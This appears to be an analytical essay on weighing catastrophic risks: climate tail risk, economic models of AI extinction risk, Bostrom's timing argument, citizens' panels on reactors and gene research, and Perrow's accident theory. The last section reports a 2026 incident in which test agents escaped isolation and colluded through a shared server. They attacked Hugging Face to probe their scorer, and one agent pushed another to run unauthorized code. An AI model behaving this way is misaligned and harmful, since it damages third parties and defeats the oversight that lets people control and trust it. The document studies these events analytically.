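If better vaccines, safer laboratories and similar measures cut the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, they would save about 183,000 American lives on average, worth $1.8 trillion. It is harder to say whether a particular programme would achieve that, and a sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that officials know how to spend the money.

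### When the expected loss has no limit

An analyst can compare a catastrophe with other harms only if its expected loss is finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss may not be finite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Economists normally assume that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. A number called gamma (γ) sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. Doubling a person's consumption cuts that value to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. An extra dollar is worth more as consumption falls, and if γ is 1 or more, the person's loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

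Now suppose the chance of a disaster cutting consumption to a fraction *c* of today's level, or lower, is 1% × *c*. The chance of a fall to a tenth or less is then 0.1%, and the chance of a fall to a thousandth or less is 0.001%. If γ is 3, the loss of welfare at *c* is (1/*c*² − 1)/2. Each tenfold drop in consumption makes the loss about 100 times greater but only 10 times less likely. Worse disasters therefore add more to the expected loss than milder ones, and the total grows without limit.

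Probabilities that shrink this slowly are called fat-tailed. To get an answer, the analyst has to assume that consumption can't fall below some floor *m*. The expected loss is then 1% × (1/*m* − 1) if γ is 3, and 1% × ln(1/*m*) if γ is 2. In the table, a loss of 1 equals a year of today's consumption, with each dollar valued as it is now.

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Expected loss if γ = 2 | Expected loss if γ = 3 |
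|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.14 | 10,000 |

The values in both columns grow without limit as the floor approaches zero, though those in the first grow very slowly. If γ is 3, an analyst could justify almost any policy by moving the floor, and climate data can't show where the floor should be.

Weitzman expected a fat tail because scientists have limited data for estimating how much the planet will warm when carbon dioxide doubles, and they must use the same data to judge how far wrong the estimate could be. This further uncertainty makes extreme warming more likely than it would otherwise seem. Drawing on published studies, he put the chance that the eventual warming would exceed 10°C at about 1%. He thought economists should stop presenting precise answers that depended on ignoring the tail, but he did not conclude that governments should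 spend everything they have on the climate.

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He pointed out that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the loss of welfare grows without limit. Together these conditions imply that society would give up almost everything to avoid any chance, however small, of losing all consumption. But people accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits. He also ran his own model with very pessimistic assumptions and found that a strong policy response could still prevent a catastrophe. Governments can cut emissions faster if they learn that the climate is more sensitive than they thought.

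Nordhaus seems right that the loss isn't infinite, since if each life has a finite value, the loss of every life on Earth is finite too. But a large finite answer can be just as sensitive to the cap, as the table shows, so Weitzman's warning about false precision still applies. Nordhaus's point about learning is also weaker for a catastrophe that happens quickly. A government can reduce emissions over decades, but it may have no time to correct a mistake with a strangelet or an engineered virus.

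### Alternatives to averaging

Some writers reject averaging over catastrophes. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that when a harm would ruin a whole system forever, the loss is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But nearly every option has some chance of contributing to ruin. Banning genetically modified crops might, very improbably, lead to a famine and then a nuclear war. If both the crops and the ban have an infinite expected loss, the rule can't rank them.

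Lee Clarke, whose "possibilistic" thinking Perrow recommended after Fukushima, made a more modest proposal in *Worst Cases* (2006). He complained that officials and experts had come to treat reasoning from probabilities as the only rational kind. He thought it was also rational to ask what would happen if the safeguards failed, however unlikely that seemed. He meant this to supplement reasoning from probabilities.

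Clarke's approach might have protected the generators at Fukushima, but it can't determine how much to spend on safety, because nobody can afford to prepare for every possible disaster. Planners who start with the more plausible ones are using probabilities again, if only roughly.

Sunstein, who usually defended cost-benefit analysis against public fear, accepted a precautionary principle for catastrophes. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and related articles, he wrote that officials should take an unlikely catastrophe seriously even when they can't estimate its probability reliably. He thought they might also pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. In the earlier example of two power technologies, a country could then reasonably spend more than Technology B's expected loss of $1 billion a year to remove the danger. Where officials can't assign any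 probabilities, Sunstein thought they might sometimes use the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

His conditions were that officials count the costs of a precaution and look for catastrophic risks that the precaution itself creates. He had long argued that a general rule of avoiding every possible harm was incoherent, because doing nothing is also risky. Supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance, defended it as a precaution against weapons of mass destruction, and the war itself had terrible consequences.

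The condition about new risks is hard to meet for the most dangerous technologies. Giving up reactors may worsen climate change, and stopping advanced AI might leave people without a defence against an engineered pandemic. If the worst outcome of both choices is extinction, the maximin rule treats them as equally bad, and officials still have to ask which choice is more likely to lead to it.

### Growth against extinction

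AI makes the choice unusually stark, because the same systems might make everyone far richer or kill everyone. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) built a simple model of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposed that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but would carry some chance of extinction each year it was used. He then asked how long society should use it.

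Let *g* be the growth rate and *δ* the yearly chance of extinction. Let *u*(*c*) be the welfare a person gets from consumption *c*, with death counted as zero. After *T* years, the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−*δT*), and consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*). (To keep things simple, Jones assumed that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once.) Expected welfare is then proportional to

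e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

Running the AI slightly longer puts everyone's welfare at risk, which costs *δ* × *u*(*c*). It also makes the survivors richer, which is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more dollar. The size of the population cancels out, because everyone shares both the danger and the gain. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain:

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g* / *δ*.

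The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones put it at about 6 for an average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. The AI is therefore worth using if the growth rate is more than six times the yearly chance of extinction. If growth is 10%, society should go ahead when that chance is 1% but never start when it is 2%. Jones called these two probabilities "completely made up", and no forecaster could confidently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

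If the chance is 1%, society goes ahead at first, but life becomes more valuable as people get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ:

| γ | Consumption when society stops, compared with today | Years of use | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
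| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If γ is 1, welfare rises without limit as people get richer, and a 55-fold increase in consumption justifies a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2 or 3, welfare approaches a ceiling, so people who already live fairly well would gain little from more consumption but would still lose everything in an extinction.

Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting, compared with ordinary growth of 2% a year:

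| What AI would bring | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth adds little to the acceptable risk. Medical progress that lengthens lives raises it much more, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. If AI doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the model would favour accepting more than a one in four chance of killing everyone.

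Few people would be comfortable with that bargain, and Jones gave one reason. His calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. He wrote that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify more caution. Perrow had made the same objection to assessors who counted deaths without asking whether a community survived, and extinction would leave nobody to rebuild.

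A more practical limitation is that society in Jones's model can only use the AI or do without it. Jones noted that it may be better to wait while researchers make the AI safer, and to apply his formula once waiting no longer helps. But waiting can also be dangerous. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies choose to spend more on safety. Faster growth may then raise the yearly risk but lower the total risk, because people become rich enough to protect themselves sooner.

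### How much to spend on safety

Jones later assumed that companies would build advanced AI and asked, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), how much society should spend on making it safer. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that would kill about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as great. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person.

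The amount people should spend on reducing a danger differs from the amount they would pay to remove it, because the spending may not work. In his main case, Jones assumed a 1% risk of extinction over ten years and that money could remove at most half of it. He also assumed that spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that possible reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

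That is a very large amount for a third of a percentage point, and it depends on guesses. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the main case buys about $3 worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, so it would be best to spend nothing. It would also be best to spend nothing if safety research were much less effective than he supposed.

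Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. These proportions reflect the ranges he chose, so they are not evidence about how dangerous AI is. But the simulations do show that someone who opposes all spending has to believe that the danger is very small, that money can't reduce it much, or some combination of the two. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that he couldn't give exactly the right number.

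### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reached a much less cautious conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. This surprised some readers, because his 2014 book on the subject had done much to spread concern about it. He compared building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejected the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing.

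His simplest model gives people alive today another 40 years on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If people gained only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. The model also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. When Bostrom discounted future years at 3% annually in a later model, his conclusion was more cautious. Applying the same discount to the simple model lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%.

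A decision-maker who can wait would usually do better still. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than the chance of dying in the meantime, which is about 2.5% a year for someone with 40 years left. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year would lower the risk by two percentage points, but about 2.5% of the people who would have survived an immediate launch would die during that year, or about 2% of everyone. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of only eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

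Bostrom thought a pause would be most useful after developers had built a system but before they released it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself. His slogan was "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. He also said that the analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

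In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65. Bostrom's models imply that older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger ones, but whether a 58-year-old should want one now depends on how dangerous he thinks the launch would be and how quickly safety is improving.

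A reader in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would cite it to argue for going faster anyway. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics separately and did not endorse it as the whole. That is a fair defence, since the paper's subtitle limits it to "mundane considerations for existing people". But the 97% figure, the least realistic number in the paper, is easy to repeat without the subtitle.

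The delays also depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured this. The October 2026 paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines how to pace AI development when the productivity of safety work is uncertain.

### Consent, distribution and future people

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a single developer of superintelligence could expose the whole world to its risks, including people who had said no. Neither Jones nor Bostrom includes a term for consent. They calculate whether a gamble is good for people on average, so the result is the same whether those people voted for it or a company imposed it on them. Perrow made the same complaint about nuclear reactors, although people living near a reactor could move away, and nobody could move away from superintelligence.

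Consent also matters because the people who decide may not want what is best for everyone. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who cared about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. He added that better safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer, since they could encourage such people to deploy AGI. Jones likewise thought that AI companies' decisions impose huge costs on others, and that leaving the companies alone would almost certainly turn out badly.

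Jones pointed out that poor people have more to gain from growth and should accept larger gambles than rich people. Bostrom argued that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the best delay. Both arguments assume that the benefits would reach these people. In Jones's model everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and in Bostrom's everyone who survives gets the new medicine. If a few companies or countries kept most of the gains, a poor farmer would face the same chance of extinction for much less in return.

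Average life expectancy also doesn't show who dies. Bostrom noted that *x* could stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The simple model, taken literally, would then favour killing 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom meant the model only as a starting point, and his later ones give less weight to very long lives. But the example shows why few people would accept life expectancy alone as a guide.

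Most of these calculations leave out future generations, for different reasons. Shulman and Thornley left them out because they wanted a policy that voters would accept. They thought a government that gave overwhelming weight to all possible future people would impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk. They also claimed an ordinary cost-benefit policy would reduce the danger of extinction by almost as much. Jones left future people out of his main estimate of safety spending to show that even a selfish society should spend heavily. When he added future people equal in number to the present population, the best amount rose from 15.8% of output to 29.5%.

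A lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, can either reduce or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. In Jones's model of growth and extinction, if γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited consumption but no medical advances, a lower rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

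The 97% threshold leaves out possible future people, the group Perrow expected to include the most victims. This matters a great deal for Bostrom's conclusion, because he showed in a 2003 article that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it makes extinction less likely.

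## Citizens' panels on dangerous technologies, 1976–2017

Jones and Bostrom calculated which gambles would be good for people on average, without asking them. A few governments have asked groups of ordinary citizens for a verdict on a dangerous technology, after giving them time to study it and question experts on both sides. The panels give some support both to those who think public fear is mostly error, and would expect it to fade under these conditions, and to those who think it expresses values, and would expect it to last.

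### Asilomar and Cambridge

The scientists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 intended to settle the safety rules themselves. About 150 molecular biologists attended the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, along with a few lawyers and journalists. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), the scientists took for granted that the research would proceed and discussed the conditions for it. Paul Berg, one of the organizers, later wrote that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*).

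The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biomedical research, based its June 1976 guidelines largely on these discussions. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure, and also relied on weakened microbes unlikely to spread to people. Nobody had proposed a role for the towns where the laboratories stood. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, called the scientists' agreement a "difficult and commendable achievement", but about five years of angry public argument followed.

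Much of the argument took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. Several of its own biology professors objected, and in June 1976 a local paper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, was happy to hold public hearings. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion* from Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had demanded public participation before Asilomar. The council later extended the moratorium. A resident who helped write later rules told Cambridge Day that the scientists' willingness to pause had alarmed people, who assumed that nobody would accept limits on safe work.

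The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had rejected both a panel of scientists and a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. He thought a scientific panel would be full of people who had already made up their minds, since the problem arose from a dispute among scientists, and that the two sides on a mixed panel would spend their time fighting over the neutral members. So he approached residents "from different walks of life", including a former mayor, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases. None of them had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

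The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports. In January 1977 it unanimously advised the council to let P3 research go ahead, under conditions stricter than the federal ones. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) lists what the city added:

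- Every P3 experiment had to use a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory.
- Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff and test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to monitor, as far as they could, whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city's health commissioner.
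- Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one local resident with no ties to the institution.

The ordinance created a city committee to review every proposal and inspect the laboratories. It banned any research too dangerous for a P3 laboratory and allowed the city to fine violators $200 a day and close their premises. The council passed it 9–0. Vellucci voted for it after his own proposal for a complete ban had failed.

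Leading scientists on both sides praised the board. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes George Wald, who opposed the research, praising the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, but thought the rule about weakened bacteria strict enough for P4 work. The board's chairman replied that it added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". But the rules did cause trouble for some researchers. The virologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge forbade experiments that the federal guidelines allowed, and the chemist Walter Gilbert went to a British biological warfare laboratory to clone a gene. The board had boasted that the danger of the universities losing money or staff "was never an issue" in its discussions. This kept the scientists' interests from influencing the board, but it also meant ignoring a real drawback of its rules.

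Nobody can show that the extra rules prevented an accident, because places with weaker rules have had no known public health crisis from this work either. Their political benefit was clearer. In 1980 Biogen was looking for a site near Harvard and MIT. Scheffler quotes an executive who preferred Cambridge, despite its stringent rules, because "the battle […] has been fought" there. Neighbouring Somerville had no rules and had not held such an inquiry. When the Genetics Institute proposed a laboratory there, 200 residents turned up to question it and the city refused a permit. The company eventually moved to Cambridge, where 130 biotech companies now hold permits. The two universities would have drawn companies to the area anyway, so the rules probably influenced which city they chose more than whether they came.

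The board had not calmed everyone, however. At Biogen's hearing, a former board member, speaking as "Mrs. Average Citizen", said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened".

### Japan and South Korea

An official chose the few people on Cambridge's board. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, invented a more representative method, the deliberative poll. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced material, questions experts, discusses the subject in groups and then answers the survey again.

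Japan's government held a deliberative poll after the Fukushima accident to help decide how much of the country's electricity should come from nuclear reactors in 2030. The options were none, 15%, or 20–25%. According to Eco-Business' *Deliberative opinion poll conducted on future energy choices*, about 300 of some 6,800 people who had answered a telephone poll came to Tokyo for a weekend in August 2012. *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations* describes policymakers who wanted to keep nuclear power and believed most people would agree. But support for the zero option rose by 14 percentage points over the three surveys, PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports, while support for the highest option stayed at 13%.

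South Korean President Moon Jae-in campaigned on a promise to stop building two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were already about 30% complete, at a cost of $1.4 billion. In 2017 he suspended construction and let a panel decide. The organizers interviewed 20,006 people by telephone and invited 500 of them to take part. Each side wrote its own chapter of a 70-page sourcebook, according to Participedia. After a month of study and a final three-day session, 471 people voted.

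| | Japan, 2012 | South Korea, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much nuclear power in 2030? | Finish or abandon two reactors? |
| Participants | 285 | 471 |
| First survey | About 33% for zero | 36.6% finish, 27.6% abandon, 35.8% undecided |
| Last survey | 46.7% for zero | 59.5% finish, 40.5% abandon |
| Government's response | Planned to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but lost the next election | Resumed construction |

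The two panels moved in opposite directions, though the Korean shift is smaller than it looks. Of the Koreans who had an opinion at the start, 57% already wanted to finish the reactors, so the final 59.5% could have come almost entirely from undecided people splitting in about the same proportion. However, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) quotes the head of the commission as saying that many participants in their 20s and 30s had changed their views.

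The Japanese shift is harder to dismiss, but more than half of it happened before the weekend began. Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options* reports a rise of only five points from the debate itself. Participants had probably been reading and thinking about the subject at home. Only about 4% of the people who answered the telephone poll came to Tokyo, so those who came may have cared about nuclear power more than most.

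The panels also answered different questions. The Japanese were choosing a national policy seventeen months after a triple meltdown, while the Koreans were deciding whether to finish two partly built reactors. The Koreans had seen no comparable accident at home, and many cited a stable supply of electricity as a reason for their vote. A Korean could consistently want to finish the reactors and also want the country to rely less on nuclear power, and many did. In the final survey, according to Power Magazine, 53.2% wanted to reduce nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level, and 9.7% wanted more. These answers are weaker evidence of a considered view, because the panel had spent most of its time on the two reactors.

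So giving people information does not have one predictable effect on their fear of reactors. In Japan, people became more opposed as they learned more, so a lack of facts does not explain their opposition. The cases of the young Koreans and the Cambridge board suggest that dread is not always a settled value and that evidence can shift it. These cases do not show which panel judged the danger correctly.

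### Bringing the public in before the calculation

Officials had written the questions for all these panels in advance. In 1996 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed involving people earlier. Its report *Understanding Risk* argues that even describing a risk requires value judgements, and that the citizens affected may have essential information even without technical training.

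The council called its alternative the "analytic-deliberative process". Officials, experts and affected citizens first discuss what the problem is, which options to compare and which harms to count. The experts then do the analysis. Everyone discusses the results and may ask the experts to calculate something else. People living near a reactor like Technology B, for instance, might ask how much land an accident would make uninhabitable and for how long. An engineer who estimates the number of deaths can estimate that too, but may not think to unless somebody asks.

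This largely answers Perrow's complaint that experts solve the wrong problem, while still leaving experts to calculate the probabilities. In Cambridge, for example, the review board reconvened in 1980 to consider Biogen and learned that many buildings near the site were served by wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would connect to them. Biogen said it would sterilize its waste before releasing it, but in 1982 a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, so identifying the right problem did not ensure that everyone took the precaution.

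The 1996 report offered other examples, but the National Academies acknowledged that many had never been carefully evaluated and that nobody had a clear definition of success. The National Research Council's later report, *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), considered the criticism that participation slows decisions and lowers their quality by including people who don't know the science. It concluded that participation, when agencies do it well, improves the quality of their decisions and makes them more legitimate to the people they affect, and so easier to carry out.

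That conclusion depends on the phrase "when done well," and it would be empty if a good process simply meant one that produced a good decision. The council avoided this by setting out principles that an agency can follow or neglect before anyone knows the result. It also found that participation has sometimes "done more harm than good" when agencies did it badly, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008). Its evidence came from environmental decisions, many of them about things like forests, fisheries and polluted sites, where an agency can often see within a few years whether a decision worked. When a decision involves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the agency may never find out whether it decided well.

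### Objections to citizens' panels

Panels take time and money. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the owner of the Shin-Kori reactors expected a three-month halt to cost about $88 million, about 6% of what it had already spent on them. That is a reasonable price for avoiding a mistake of that size but far too much for a routine decision. In 1996 the National Academies accepted that concerns about time and money were legitimate and recommended fitting the process to the decision. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the 2008 review found that the delays were usually worth it.

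A government that organizes a panel can also try to control it. Sullivan chose the Cambridge board himself, and although he wanted unbiased members, one of them, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was close to Science for the People. Random selection makes a panel harder to control. The results in Japan and South Korea also suggest that neither government rigged its panel, since Japanese officials had expected support for nuclear power and Moon had campaigned against the reactors. But a panel can be useful to a politician whatever it decides. Moon was able to abandon an awkward promise, and World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes him thanking the citizens for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people".

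It is easier to influence a panel through the question it is given and the material it reads. Japan's participants chose among three options set by the government. The Koreans let opponents write part of the material, which helps with biased facts but not with a badly chosen question. The Cambridge board's task was to decide whether genetic engineering research endangered public health, and it considered "philosophical issues" about the technology to be outside that task. The Harvard geneticist George Church later complained that the Cambridge debate had dealt almost entirely with accidental releases and had "completely ignored" bioterrorism. The experts had framed the danger as an accident, and residents learning the subject from them had little reason to think of anything else. Involving citizens earlier would help only if someone taking part had thought of the missing danger.

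Governments can ignore a panel's advice. Cambridge turned its board's advice into law and Moon followed his panel's, but Japan's plan to give up nuclear power lasted only until a new party took power. White (2015), in *Japan’s 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, calls the Japanese case the first time public participation had actually influenced the direction of the country's policy. A government could promise in advance to obey a panel, or at least to explain in public why it had not. It is less clear that a government should always follow a panel. The 285 people in Tokyo had studied the subject, but nobody had elected them, and millions of voters chose the next government. Opinions also change. In a survey from January 2026, 90% of South Koreans considered nuclear power necessary and 70% wanted planned new reactors to go ahead, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases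 Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*. Those respondents had not deliberated, but a government would find it hard to convince them that a panel of 471 people had settled the matter in 2017.

The most difficult objection concerns the people a panel leaves out. In 2020 a South Korean panel considered whether to build more storage for spent fuel at the Wolsong nuclear plant in Gyeongju. Local residents were 81.4% in favour, but Moon Chaeseok, in *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*, reported that anti-nuclear groups called the result invalid because the process excluded people in neighbouring Ulsan. The organizers replied, in Asia Economy's *Review Committee*, that civic groups in Ulsan had boycotted the process. The boycott excuses the organizers for the groups' absence, but they could still have invited ordinary residents of Ulsan at random.

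A wider sample can include the next city, and in principle the next country. The Shin-Kori reactors stand on the coast facing Japan, but Japanese citizens had no vote on them. Future people will inherit the spent fuel but can't take part in any panel. Organizers can ask some participants to speak for them, but nobody can check whether they are saying what future people would want. Cost-benefit analysis has an advantage here that Perrow did not acknowledge. An analyst can count a death abroad or in 2100 as equal to a death next door, even if none of the neighbours would have mentioned it.

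## How much risk from AI is acceptable, to its developers and to the public, 2018–2026

The South Korean panel could draw on half a century of experience with reactors, whereas people judging advanced AI have a few years of experience with systems that developers replace every few months. Some researchers have therefore borrowed from the study of older accidents, and several started with Perrow.

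### Does Perrow's theory fit AI?

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many uses of AI might be even more prone than nuclear power to system accidents, in which failures combine in ways nobody foresaw and leave no time to recover. He gave four reasons. Even the designers of a neural network can't fully follow how it reaches a decision. Systems that trade shares or defend computer networks act faster than a person can step in. The owners of AI systems want performance as well as safety. Rivalry between companies or countries also tempts them to release systems they have barely tested.

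The first two reasons are Perrow's complexity and tight coupling. The other two would make accidents more likely in any industry. Maas also made an exception for programs that advise judges on sentencing. A biased one can do serious harm, but courts act on its advice slowly enough for people to look for errors. So the theory applies to some uses of AI better than others, and "AI" may be as broad a category as "chemical plants" was on Perrow's chart.

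Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, disagreed with Maas about coupling. They thought AI models were very complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change, and gave the example of a language model that could operate a car's brakes and steering. They suggested that a screen asking the passenger to confirm each action would loosen the coupling, though it would be little help in an emergency stop.

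They differ partly because Maas was thinking of trading and warfare, and Bianchi and colleagues mostly of language software. But Perrow gave no way to measure coupling, so the disagreement would be hard to settle even for a single system.

Bianchi and colleagues also wrote that Chernobyl happened very much as Perrow had outlined. But according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the 1999 edition of Perrow's book attributes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of *Challenger* to serious management failures that the technology had not made inevitable.

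In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply that diagnosis to AI and argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but failed to act on them. The organizations underestimated risks, rewarded growth over caution, always rushed and discouraged bad news. They assumed that safe parts would make a safe system, and blamed operators when it failed. If this is right, a company that calls its accident inevitable may just be excusing itself for ignoring a warning.

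Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, because they think such questions distract from the organizations that build and use it. This is harder to accept, because the behaviour of a system's parts matters in any theory about how they interact, and some AI systems now look for ways around their controls.

### The July 2026 incident

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's argument to a particular AI system requires an account of the relevant interactions. Such accounts exist for an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by itself, one action after another.) On 26 August, OpenAI published its explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and METR,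 a non-profit that tests AI models, released its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 then took part in an attack that reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

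Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

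There was a hidden interaction, because the agents all installed software from one shared server and turned it into a message board. Perrow had named multipurpose equipment as a sign of complexity, and this server connected agents that the designers had treated as separate. OpenAI believes the agents picked up the habit of cooperating in other training, in which it had deliberately let agents work together.

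The people in charge misread the symptoms, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared server. The security team closed some of the gaps it had found and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. But the leaders of that response didn't know the board existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

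The evidence for tight coupling is weaker. Three Mile Island's four failures took thirteen seconds, whereas the first message between agents appeared on 12 May, two months before the attack. A test is also easy to interrupt, since stopping it does no physical damage. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The agents did move quickly. Within a few hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, another gave it permission and a six-minute deadline, and it went ahead. A person reading the records the next morning would have been too late to stop it. But the speed mattered mainly because nobody was watching, since people could have stopped the whole test at any time.

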